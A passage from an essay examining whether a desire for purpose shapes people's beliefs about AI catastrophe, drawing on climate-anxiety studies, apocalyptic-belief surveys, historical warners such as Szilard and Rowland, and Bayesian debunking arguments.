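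Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, which replaced the goal of survival with the goal of improving the odds of it, is a fairly good example of purpose following from fear. If adopting the new goal was a way of coping, he needed it because he already believed in the catastrophe.

### Ojala's studies of young people

Maria Ojala applied these ideas to climate change in *How do children cope with global climate change?* (2012), a survey of 293 Swedish 12-year-olds. The children rated how true statements were of them when something reminded them of climate change. Statements about meaning-focused coping included having faith in humanity and trusting scientists to find a solution. Those about problem-focused coping included searching for information about what a child can do. Ojala also measured a kind of emotion-focused coping she calls de-emphasising the threat, such as thinking that the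 problem is exaggerated or that warmer summers will be nice.

Children who used more problem-focused coping did more for the environment, but they had also felt somewhat more anxious and sad during the past week. The link with anxiety and sadness disappeared once Ojala controlled for how much they worried about climate change. It was also much weaker in children who used a lot of meaning-focused coping. An increase of one standard deviation in problem-focused coping went with 0.44 standard deviations more negative feeling in children who used little meaning-focused coping, compared with 0.10 in those who used a lot, and the smaller figure could be due to chance.

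Ojala (2013), in *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, asked 321 pupils with an average age of 17 similar questions. The table shows how each way of coping correlated with their worry, behaviour and feelings. Correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 here could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Meaning-focused | Problem-focused | De-emphasising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | 0.33 | 0.55 | −0.47 |
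| Environmental behaviour | 0.30 | 0.68 | −0.49 |
| Optimism about climate change | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Negative feelings in the past week | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

Pupils who used meaning-focused coping tended to worry more about the climate, yet they were slightly more satisfied with their lives. Pupils who played the threat down worried less and did less about it. So meaning-focused coping doesn't seem to work by making the danger look small.

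Meaning-focused coping may not lead to action by itself, however. It no longer clearly predicted what the pupils did once Ojala accounted for problem-focused coping and for their values, knowledge and conversations with family and friends. Problem-focused coping correlated highly with behaviour partly because the questions overlapped. Talking to family and friends about how to help counted as coping, and trying to influence one's parents counted as behaviour.

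Another of Ojala's studies included 90 children, 146 secondary-school pupils and 112 young adults (average age about 23). According to the systematic review *Positive Youth Development in the Context of Climate Change*, all three groups found hope mainly through meaning-focused strategies. To control worry, they mostly either distanced themselves from the problem or tried to do something about it.

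These studies fit AI-risk culture less well than the term "meaning-focused coping" suggests. Most of Ojala's statements about meaning-focused coping concern trust in other people, including politicians. Heroic responsibility is almost the opposite, since Harry tells Hermione that she can't leave the problem to whoever is in charge. Ines's audits are closer to problem-focused coping, which was associated with more distress. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope* warns that this kind of coping can exaggerate personal responsibility and lead to guilt or burnout, and effective altruists say much the same about their own movement.

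Ojala also asked the 12-year-olds whether they had found a purpose in life. Purpose correlated at 0.31 with problem-focused coping and at only 0.13 with meaning-focused coping. Looking for ways to help may have given some children a purpose, or children who already had one may have been more likely to look.

### Same score, opposite histories

Petra and Owen, two invented people, work for the same AI-safety group. In December a psychologist asks them for their p(doom) and for a rating of how much purpose they have in life, from 1 to 7. Both answer 30% and 6. If she had also asked in January and June, she would have recorded very different histories:

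| Person | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 30%, purpose 2 | 30%, purpose 2 | 30%, purpose 6 |
| Owen | 3%, purpose 2 | 3%, purpose 6 | 30%, purpose 6 |

Petra was already worried when she joined in the autumn, and the work gave her a purpose. Owen joined in the spring because he was lonely and wanted to do something important, and his estimate rose only after he had made friends there. The purpose hypothesis might explain Owen's 30% but not Petra's. A cross-sectional survey, which asks each person only once, couldn't distinguish the two. Surveying a thousand more people like them would measure the correlation more precisely but still wouldn't show whether the fear or the sense of purpose came first.

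The psychologist could ask them how they came to believe, but memory is unreliable on this point. In interviews for *What's in It for Them?*, adolescent climate activists said that their awareness of injustice, and of other people's failure to act, had motivated them, which is the order the reverse explanation predicts. But Owen might sincerely remember that the arguments came first even if loneliness did, because arguments are a more respectable reason for believing something.

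Researchers can read a correlation in either direction. *The Beyond-Human Natural World* cites a meta-analysis that links environmental behaviour to meaning in life, and suggests that meaning drives people to act. It also describes interviews in which committed volunteers say they act because doing so gives their lives meaning. The interviews are some evidence that a wish for meaning draws people to a cause, which is part of the purpose hypothesis, but they don't suggest that this wish made anyone believe in environmental damage.

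### Studies that follow people over time

Recent meta-analyses have found that fear, distress and action tend to go together. idw's *Study* (2025), a press release about a meta-analysis by Clara Kühner and colleagues, reports that people with more climate anxiety have lower well-being but do more for the environment and support climate policy more. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the relationship of eco-emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies of young adults and found that anxiety about the environment correlated at about 0.3 with each of depression, general anxiety and stress. These correlations don't show which came first. *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) makes the same criticism of most research on climate anxiety and mental health.

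McLean (2024), in *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?*, surveyed 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand five times, a month apart, and compared each person with their own usual levels. People who were more anxious than usual did not do noticeably more for the environment the next month, nor were they noticeably less anxious the month after doing more than usual. Most participants had very little climate anxiety, which may have made any effect hard to detect.

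Salla Veijonaho studied climate distress in Finnish adolescents, some of whom she followed for three years. According to the University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents*, those who were more distressed about the climate generally did more about it. But when pupils became more distressed than was usual for them, they tended to do less than usual a year later, and when they did more than usual, their distress tended to rise afterwards. Veijonaho suggests that action can teach young people how large the problem is, and that some take too much responsibility for it.

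Hopeful adolescents who trusted society, by contrast, took more action after their distress rose, and taking more action did not make them more anxious. This fits the idea that trust helps people turn fear into action, though trusting adolescents may also have had kinder parents or easier lives.

An experiment provides better evidence, because the researchers controlled what came first. In *Identifying coping strategies that regulate negative climate emotions without reducing pro-environmental behavior*, Dreissigacker, Michal and colleagues (2026) used a film to make 313 people feel bad about climate change, then randomly assigned them to meaning-focused coping, acceptance of their feelings or distraction. Afterwards, a task measured environmental behaviour that took real time and effort. Distraction reduced bad feelings most, but people in the meaning-focused group were the most likely to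 make the effort and had more positive feelings than the others.

In this experiment, fear came first, then meaning, then action, as in Petra's case. The researchers only compared three strategies with one another, so we can't tell whether meaning made people do more or the other two made them do less. Coping with a film for a few minutes is also very different from pursuing a career. Still, the result shows that searching for meaning after becoming afraid can affect how much people do. None of these studies tested whether finding meaning changed how serious people thought the threat was, which is what we would most like to know about AI.

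### Why climate change is a useful comparison

On a Tufts University site, Ojala writes that school and the media evoked young people's feelings about climate change. The 12-year-olds she studied did not invent the problem to make their lives more interesting. They answered in ordinary classrooms, so they were less self-selected than people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk. The danger also doesn't depend on how they feel. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as quoted by Rana and colleagues, says that human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming", of about 1.1°C by 2011–2020.

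We can therefore explain why a Swedish child believes in global warming without asking how the belief benefits her. If she also finds purpose in fighting global warming, we wouldn't conclude that she believes in it for the sake of that purpose. This is a good reason not to draw the same conclusion about an AI researcher merely because he finds his work meaningful.

However, learning about a danger isn't enough to give someone a sense of purpose. The University of Helsinki's *Four groups of adolescents experiencing climate distress identified in longitudinal study* reports that half of the more than 3,000 Helsinki adolescents studied neither felt much distress about climate change nor denied that it exists. This group also had the highest well-being. If two classmates hear the same lesson and only one becomes a campaigner, the lesson can't explain the difference, but a stronger need to matter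 might. Such a need could therefore still be a reason for joining, even when fear comes before the sense of purpose.

The comparison is weaker for AI because nobody has measured the probability of AI catastrophe as scientists have measured the temperature, and experts' estimates differ enormously. Although a child's desire for an important task doesn't affect how warm the world is, an adult with the same desire can choose which AI expert to trust, so motivated reasoning can shape beliefs about AI risk much more easily.

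The belief that climate change will wipe out humanity would be a closer comparison, since it goes far beyond the measured warming. Rana and colleagues call the climate and ecological crises an existential threat that could lead to human extinction, although the sentence they quote about warming doesn't include that claim. Researchers could ask young people separately whether the planet is warming and how likely extinction is. If a need for purpose inflates beliefs where the evidence is disputed, it should predict their answers about extinction much better than their answers about warming.

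### Can a purpose found later keep a belief alive?

Purpose might still explain why Petra keeps believing. Suppose that in her second year she sees evidence that, by her own standards, should lower her estimate from 30% to 10%. Like Ines in her fourth year, she now has a reason to find fault with the evidence. If she lowers her estimate only to 25%, her purpose may explain why it is still 15 points too high, even though it had nothing to do with her original estimate.

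Some climate activists may find a sense of purpose after becoming afraid. One activist interviewed for *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* said that the community "gives me a sense of purpose" and reduced her anxiety. She would presumably lose both benefits if she left. Of the activists who had left, 53% mentioned obstacles such as conflict, problems with the community or insensitivity about race, gender or class, compared with 22% of those who had stayed. This difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, people can leave an activist group without changing their minds about the climate, or stay for their friends after their worry has faded.

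Climate change is a poor test of whether a sense of purpose helps people keep a belief despite contrary evidence, because the evidence still supports warming. Groups whose prophecies failed are more informative. Dorothy Martin, for example, kept her vocation after she gave up the date she had prophesied.

The way people cope may also determine which beliefs they protect. Ojala's meaning-focused pupils tended to be optimistic about the climate. This is partly because trusting scientists to find a solution is nearly the same as optimism, but people who cope through trust also have a reason to ignore signs that scientists and politicians are failing. Petra may hold on to too low an estimate of the risk if she copes with her fear of AI by trusting governments to control it, or too high an estimate if she copes by making herself indispensable.

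Researchers could test this by following newcomers to AI-safety groups for two years, asking regularly about their p(doom), their sense of purpose and what they rely on to keep going. They could then show some participants good news about AI safety and others equally strong bad news. If a purpose found in the work keeps p(doom) high, the people whose purpose had grown most since joining should lower their p(doom) less than their colleagues after good news, but raise it just as much after bad news. The effect should be smallest in people who could move to an equally meaningful job, because they would lose less by learning that the danger had passed.

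## What has been measured in people who expect catastrophe?

A study that followed newcomers to AI-safety groups would miss what they felt before they joined. Surveys of the public are more likely to reach people before they join, but the most detailed one, *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026), asks about the end of the world in general, not AI.

### Five beliefs about the end

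The psychologist Matthew Billet and his team developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. It measures how soon people expect the world to end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think a god or other supernatural force will, how much influence they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. In mid-2025 the team gave it to 1,409 American adults, who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims or people with no religion. They had published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand.

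*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of Americans surveyed agreed that the world would end while they were alive. Billet told DW that some people take this to mean the collapse of civilisation, or its transformation into something better, rather than extinction.

Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They rated how severe it was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support each of three extreme responses: spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. The table combines results from Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and StudyFinds' *Doomsday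 Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

| Belief about the end | Attitudes that went with it |
|---|---|
| It is near | Seeing global risks as more severe, more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing global risks as more severe, more support for extreme action |
| A divine force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some control over it | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |
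| It will be a good thing | More tolerance of risk, more support for extreme action |

According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. A single measure would need a correlation of about 0.4 to account for as much, which is high for a survey of attitudes. But some of this is overlap between the questions, since someone who has just said that humans will soon destroy the world will likely also take nuclear war seriously.

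The researchers found the last row of the table puzzling, since people who welcome the end have no obvious reason to fight global risks. The result didn't change when they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. One possible explanation is that two of the three extreme responses are themselves rather apocalyptic. A person who hopes for a new world might like the idea of overthrowing the social order, whatever the reason.

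The survey provides much less evidence about AI. If the five groups were equal in size, only about 280 people answered questions about technology, a category that included disinformation as well as AI, and no participant gave a p(doom). Most people in AI-risk culture are also not religious. Nonreligious participants thought the end of the world was further off than other participants did and rarely saw it as a good thing, but they were about as likely to think that humans could cause it.

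Age was one of the clearer predictors of these beliefs. Younger people generally held them more strongly, except among evangelicals and Muslims. Felton quotes the paper's finding that socioeconomic status and political orientation each explained less than 6% of the differences in belief, and ethnicity and gender less than 2% each. The beliefs were also distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death, and they still predicted people's responses to risk after the researchers allowed for neuroticism. So expecting the end doesn't seem to be just a symptom of an anxious personality.

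### Does a personal role make threats easier to bear?

The question about personal control comes closest to measuring the heroic role. If people believed in danger because it gave them something important to do, those who felt they could influence the end should see global risks as more severe. UC Irvine reports that people saw more risk if they thought the end was near or that humans would cause it, but doesn't report whether people who felt in control did too. It reports that they tolerated more risk and were more willing to accept dramatic intervention by governments. Their tolerance of risk fits the purpose hypothesis a little awkwardly, because we wouldn't expect a hero to put up with the danger she wants to defeat.

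Billet went further in his interview with DW, saying that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. He also said that such beliefs help people cope with an uncertain world.

The survey supports part of this, since a sense of control and a positive view of the end both went with more tolerance of risk. But tolerating a risk in this survey meant being prepared to accept it despite the harm it might do, and people can do that while still feeling anxious, as some drivers do. The survey also can't show that the beliefs caused the tolerance. Billet's remark doesn't apply to someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because that person has a role but no utopia to look forward to.

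### Looking for meaning in the apocalypse

In the student experiment by Kaslon and colleagues, a threat to meaning strengthened belief in the apocalypse, but only among people who already felt that their lives had little meaning. Kaslon's thesis, *An existential function of doomsday*, tests whether this belief makes such people's lives feel more meaningful. He measured crisis of meaning and cynicism in 202 people recruited online. Some then read an article with evidence that the end of the world was near, while others read that the end of bookstores was near. He then asked how meaningful their lives felt at that moment.

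He predicted that reading about the apocalypse would give people who were in crisis or very cynical a greater sense of meaning, but it didn't. This is evidence against the idea that belief in catastrophe supplies the meaning people want. It isn't strong, because reading one article may not change what anyone believes, and this one wasn't a call to action. A better experiment would tell half the readers how they could help prevent the apocalypse and see whether only they felt better.

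People might also like the idea of the end of the world because it settles what will happen. In an online study, West and Shariff (2018, *Uncertainty and Apocalyptic Thinking*) found that people who disliked uncertainty more were more willing to endorse apocalyptic beliefs. They hadn't yet tested whether one caused the other. In the case of AI, this motive would fit someone with a p(doom) of 95% or 0.01% better than someone with a p(doom) of 10%, which leaves the outcome more uncertain.

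Changing how people think for a few minutes doesn't seem to affect apocalyptic belief much. In *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism*, Good (2026) tested the effects of thinking abstractly versus concretely, and of focusing on making gains versus preventing losses. Neither had a significant effect on belief in an imminent end or in the need to prepare for one.

### What the public thinks about extinction

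In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But people use "somewhat likely" loosely. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) instead asked 436 Americans, in two groups, for the percentage chance of human extinction this century from any cause. The median answer was 5%. In a group of 143 Chinese people it was 15%, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

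The averages in the two American groups were 20% and 15%, much higher than the medians, because a minority gave very large numbers. The purpose hypothesis is mostly about people like those in this minority. To test it, researchers would need to know whether they have a stronger desire to matter than the people who said 5%.

Coleman and colleagues also asked 251 Americans how much various people and institutions could do to reduce the risk if they wanted to. On a seven-point scale, governments scored 5.8, companies 4.9 and influential individuals 3.9, while typical citizens came last at 3.0. So the public takes extinction fairly seriously but doesn't think ordinary people can do much about it. Respondents may rate their own influence higher, though, since few people consider themselves typical.

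Two of their experiments help to explain why people who worry about catastrophe so rarely make a career of preventing it. In the first, 1,000 Americans were asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority. The median answer was 20%. Other participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people, which made them notice how much worse extinction would be. Their median was 9.5%, but they were no more inclined than the first group to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare or homelessness.

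The second experiment, with 568 participants, tested a short course on expected value, the method of multiplying probabilities by stakes that effective altruists use to compare careers. Learning the method had no effect on how highly people ranked extinction as a priority.

Ines could justify her change of job with this kind of multiplication, but these experiments suggest that most people who see the numbers carry on as before. Fifteen minutes may also be too short to persuade anybody.

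### What specialists disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them leading AI researchers and executives, argue about the risks of AI. They used several language models to break each argument down into its premises, including unstated ones, and two people checked a sample. They found 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk.

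Most of the disagreement about existential risk was over forecasts and over what causes what. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts, and values weren't the main source of disagreement. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

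Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why people argue as they do, and they note that what someone says on a podcast may not reflect how they reached their opinion. Still, their results show that a wish for purpose would have to act mainly through predictions, because people can fool themselves more easily about what machines will do in 2035 than about a published test score. This applies equally to optimists who want to build AI and pessimists who want to stop them.

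Across all the topics studied, pessimists used slightly more premises per conclusion than optimists (5.85 compared with 5.47). A critic might call this rationalisation. The researchers suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue their case more fully, which seems at least as likely given that the programme was about the wonders of technology.

### A study that could test the purpose hypothesis

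None of these studies measured how much people wanted to matter before they first heard the case for AI doom. Larger surveys of LessWrong users, or of the well-being of people who work on AI safety, can't fill this gap because everyone in them has already heard the case. Researchers would have to survey people who haven't heard it yet and follow them over time.

Researchers could start with students in a compulsory first-year course, who wouldn't have chosen to learn about AI. In the first week, before the subject came up, the students would answer questions about how much they wanted to be important and admired, with no mention of AI. They would also report their p(doom), how lonely they were, how much they enjoyed abstract arguments and what they already knew about AI. The questionnaire in *Longtermism Beliefs* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) can distinguish people who call themselves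 longtermists from those who don't, so it would help to separate caring about the distant future from wanting to be the person who saves it. Few students would be completely new to the idea of AI catastrophe after the publicity in September 2026, so the researchers should analyse those who had heard least about it separately.

All the students would then have the same lessons on the arguments for and against AI doom, because those who want to be important might otherwise seek out the arguments and become more worried just from knowing them better. A random half of the students would spend the final hour on what people like them could do to prevent a catastrophe, and the other half on the history of chess programs.

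Afterwards, the researchers would ask the students to estimate the chance of catastrophe if nobody did more to prevent it than people do today. Learning that many capable people could join the effort is a good reason to think catastrophe is less likely overall, but it is no reason to change this estimate. If the hour on careers raised the estimate, especially among students who wanted to matter, that would be good evidence that the heroic role itself was affecting their judgement.

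To test whether people keep a belief for the wrong reasons, researchers could ask them in advance how they would respond to new evidence. Suppose a student with a p(doom) of 10% says that she would lower it to 4% if an AI passed an important safety test and raise it to 16% if it failed. The AI passes, but she lowers her estimate only to 8%, four points above her own prediction. Nobody else had to decide how strong the evidence was. In a single case, she might just have looked at the test more closely. But if students who wanted to matter regularly changed their estimates less than they had predicted after good news, and not after bad news, that would be hard to explain except by their desire to matter.

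The study would need a separate measure for each of the four routes:

| Route | Measure | Result for the purpose hypothesis | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Membership of AI-risk and other groups two years later | Students who want to matter join AI-risk groups more often, even after allowing for loneliness | They join no more often than others |
| What probability they assign | Change in p(doom) after the lessons | It rises more in students who want to matter, especially after the hour on careers | It changes equally in both |
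| Whether they keep the belief | Promised changes compared with actual ones | Students who want to matter fall short after good news only | They keep their promises as well as others do |
| How much they sacrifice | Hours and money given, among people with the same p(doom) | Students who want to matter give more | They give no more than others |

If students who wanted to matter were equally keen to join groups working on pandemics or poverty, that desire would explain why they joined a group but not why they chose one working on AI.

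Few students would join any AI-risk group, so the study would have to be large. If 1% of the half who care less about mattering joined one, and 2% of the half who care more did, the researchers would need about 4,600 students, 2,300 in each half, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if students dropped out.

With that many students, finding no difference in p(doom) would be informative. If their estimates varied about as much as those in Coleman's second American group, the study would have the same chance of detecting a gap of less than two points between the halves. Suppose the students who most wanted to matter heard the same arguments as their classmates and ended up with nearly the same p(doom), and the hour on careers made no difference. The purpose hypothesis would then be wrong about how students like these form their estimates, though it could still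 be right about which of them go to the meetings.

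## Does a warner's sense of purpose bear on whether the warning is true?

If a study of students found that wanting to matter raises their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, it would help explain some people's estimates, but it would not change how dangerous AI is. People who hoped to save the world, or who found their life's purpose in a warning, have sometimes been right.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

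The physicist Leo Szilard was talking about saving mankind before he knew how to release nuclear energy. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he describes a conversation in Berlin in 1932 with Otto Mandl, a timber merchant who had introduced H. G. Wells to German readers. Mandl thought that people need heroism, and that humanity could save itself from endless wars by directing this need into an effort to leave the Earth. Szilard wasn't sure he agreed, but he replied that if he wanted to help save mankind in this way, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system. He told this story nearly thirty years later, so hindsight may have shaped it, although Mandl's widow said that every word was true. In *Moonshine*, the first chapter of his history of the atomic bomb, Richard Rhodes describes saving the world as Szilard's deepest ambition.

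In September 1933 Szilard read that the physicist Lord Rutherford had dismissed industrial-scale atomic energy as moonshine. While crossing a London street, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it could sustain a chain reaction. The historian Barton Bernstein points out that this was five years before the discovery of fission and twelve before the bomb. Szilard knew from one of Wells's novels what such a reaction could do to cities, so he assigned his chain reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

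Leo Szilard had very little evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. He later suspected indium, but his own experiments ruled it out, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that German chemists had split uranium, and he took up the idea again, this time successfully.

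Szilard wanted to save the world and had spent five years on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, so he had a strong motive to keep believing in it. He still gave it up when his experiments failed. He had been right that a bomb was possible. His fear that Germany might build one first was reasonable, but Germany never came close to building one.

### Rowland and Molina on ozone

Mario Molina had no such ambition when he joined Sherwood Rowland's laboratory in California as a young chemist in 1973. In his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, *Mario J. Molina*, he recalls that he chose to study chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, "simply out of scientific curiosity". Scientists thought CFCs were harmless because they react with almost nothing. Within three months, he and Rowland had worked out that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, where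 ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy the ozone that protects life from that light. Alarmed, they decided to tell politicians and journalists as well as other scientists, because they thought society wouldn't act otherwise.

*F. Sherwood Rowland* (Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara, 2022) reports that when Rowland's wife asked how the work was going, he answered, "Good, but it might be the end of the world." In Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, his answer is more confident: he thinks it does mean the end of the world. In 1997 Rowland asked whether someone who finds a threat to the environment isn't responsible for doing "enough so that action actually takes place". This is close to Harry's heroic responsibility, because by that standard a scientist who only publishes the warning has not done enough.

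In 1974 their evidence was a calculation from laboratory reaction rates, and nobody had detected a loss of ozone. For almost a decade Rowland received hardly any invitations to give seminars, few students applied to work with him, and someone suggested that he was a KGB agent. The United States banned CFCs in aerosol cans in 1978, but most other action came only after Joseph Farman and his colleagues reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Field studies confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The original theory was right about the cause but had not predicted the hole, which also depends on reactions in polar clouds.

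Molina's purpose followed his discovery, whereas Szilard's ambition preceded his discovery. So the order in which a person acquires a purpose and a belief can help explain the belief, but we can't tell from it whether the belief is true.

### Boisjoly and Ehrlich

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals on earlier flights, and the worst damage had followed the coldest launch. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that a failure could kill the crew. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued against launching the Challenger the next morning. Managers overruled them, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly gave his warnings as part of an engineer's ordinary duty, but he later found a vocation in lecturing on professional ethics.

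Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, was at least as committed. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He had some evidence, since the world's population was growing by about 2% a year and India had recently suffered two terrible harvests. He helped found a movement for smaller families, argued for it on television, and had a vasectomy after the birth of his only child. Famines killed many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than he had predicted, partly because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded much more.

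The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, argues that behaviour involving sacrifice or risk helps to distinguish people who really believe in a disaster from those who merely enjoy the idea. In a May 2012 poll, 8% of people said the apocalypse would come that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Yet few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Climate scientists who are anxious about the future, or who decide not to have children, look much more like genuine believers.

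This is a good test of sincerity, but Levy also suggests that few people will really believe in an apocalypse without good evidence. Ehrlich was sincere, and so was Charles Laughead, who lost his job over a predicted flood that never came. Levy has a better reason for treating Ehrlich differently from climate scientists: Ehrlich's predictions convinced relatively few experts. Levy thinks it is probably too soon to judge the experts who fear AI.

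### Why famous warners are a biased sample

People remember Szilard, Rowland and Boisjoly because events proved them right. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy collected more recent cases in their book *Warnings* (2017). They use the name "Cassandras" for experts whose accurate warnings are ignored, after the woman in Greek myth who could see the future but was never believed. Their examples include experts who foresaw the flooding of New Orleans and the collapse of Bernie Madoff's investment fraud.

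In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says he began by noticing how often an investigation after a disaster finds an expert who saw it coming. A reader objected that he could write blogs predicting economic collapse, one for each major city in the world, and be right about a few without being a genius. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a professional investor, similarly criticizes the book it reviews for praising someone who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. The reviewer says that thousands of equally competent people warn about one company or another, and that he ignores most of them because their good warnings look so much like their bad ones.

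Suppose 1,000 experts each warn of a different disaster, 700 of them feel that warning the world is their mission, and 20 of the disasters happen. If a sense of mission has nothing to do with being right, about 14 of the 20 correct experts will have it. A writer who interviews only those 20 may conclude that a sense of mission suggests a warning is true. It would be just as common among the 980 experts who were wrong, but writers seldom investigate disasters that didn't happen.

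A critic can make the same mistake by collecting only failed prophets. It can also be hard to tell whether a warning failed. The reviewer describes the Y2K crisis, when people feared computers would break down at the start of 2000, as one of the book's failed warnings. But programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the warning may have been correct and useful.

### The genetic fallacy and debunking

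Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Szilard's interest in atomic energy came partly from a novel and perhaps from a conversation about heroism, but neither affects how many neutrons uranium gives off.

The cause of a belief can matter to whether we should hold it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. A man who believed that the baby was a boy only because he had always wanted a nephew would have no reason for his belief, though he might be right.

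Debunking arguments rely on the principle that a belief is unjustified if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. If a faulty fire alarm rings at noon every day, its ringing at noon is no evidence of a fire, though the building may still be burning. Likewise, a belief undermined in this way may still be true, but the believer needs another reason to hold it.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) argues that philosophers cannot consistently undermine only selected moral views by pointing to their evolutionary origins, because a more sweeping version of the argument would threaten all moral views. Dismissing belief in AI doom as the product of a need to matter creates a similar problem, since people who build AI or want to speed it up may have the same need.

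Critics who want to debunk a p(doom) have to show that its holder would have given the same figure even if the evidence had pointed the other way. Showing that she enjoys feeling important isn't enough. Ines's first estimate of 10% doesn't fit this description, because she took it from a survey of researchers and would have given a lower figure if they had.

In her fourth year, however, she stays at 8% when by her own standards the evidence supports 2%. Because of the debunking argument, she should lower her estimate to 2%, but not to zero, since she still has the evidence for 2%. Someone who believed in AI doom purely out of a wish for purpose should return to what he would have thought without that wish, which depends partly on how likely he thinks any given century is to be history's turning point.

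Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often we can reasonably keep our opinion by attributing bias to the people who disagree with us. A critic who dismisses Ines in this way needs a reason to think he is less biased than she is. He may enjoy being one of the few people who haven't fallen for AI doom, and a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People" is somewhat flattering to anyone who resists the idea.

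### How much does a sense of purpose tell us?

Suppose 1,000 people each warn of a different danger, and 100 of the dangers are real. A warning picked at random then has a 10% chance of being true. Suppose also that 80% of the people who are right find purpose in their warnings, compared with 90% of those who are wrong. Then 80 true warnings and 810 false ones come from people who find purpose in them. Learning that a warner finds purpose in her warning therefore lowers the chance that it is true from 10% to about 9% (80 out of 890).

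Even if false prophets are especially likely to find purpose in their warnings, a warner's sense of purpose is only weak evidence that the warning is false, because most of the people who are right find purpose too. On the same numbers, a warner with no sense of purpose would have an 18% chance of being right, but only 110 of the 1,000 warners lack one.

Giving a warning in order to have a purpose is much more damaging than finding purpose in a warning, because the desire for a purpose could make someone raise the alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose a reader knows only that a possible danger has a 10% chance of being real. She asks an expert and has to decide how much to trust the answer.

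An impartial expert warns of 80% of real dangers and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 possible dangers, he would warn of 80 real ones and 90 false ones, so his warning raises the probability to 80 out of 170, or about 47%. An expert who longs to be a hero warns of 95% of real dangers and 50% of false ones, or 95 and 450 out of the same 1,000. His warning raises the probability only to about 17%. The table adds an expert with a motive to reassure people:

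| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger if the expert doesn't warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Wants to warn | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Wants to reassure | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often people who want to matter raise false alarms about AI. But the example shows why a motive is a reason to discount a warning rather than ignore it. Even the would-be hero's warning should raise our estimate of the danger. If he says there is nothing to worry about, that should lower our estimate more than the same statement from an impartial expert would.

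The same kind of discount applies to reassurance. In an interview with Big Think, Clarke recalls that the tobacco industry paid experts to say smoking wasn't a problem. People who own shares in an AI company, or who love building AI and want to continue, also have a motive to find it safe. If someone with this motive issues a warning anyway, it should count for more, as the 53% in the table suggests. A warning from the head of an AI company is harder to weigh, because that person may have both kinds of motive.

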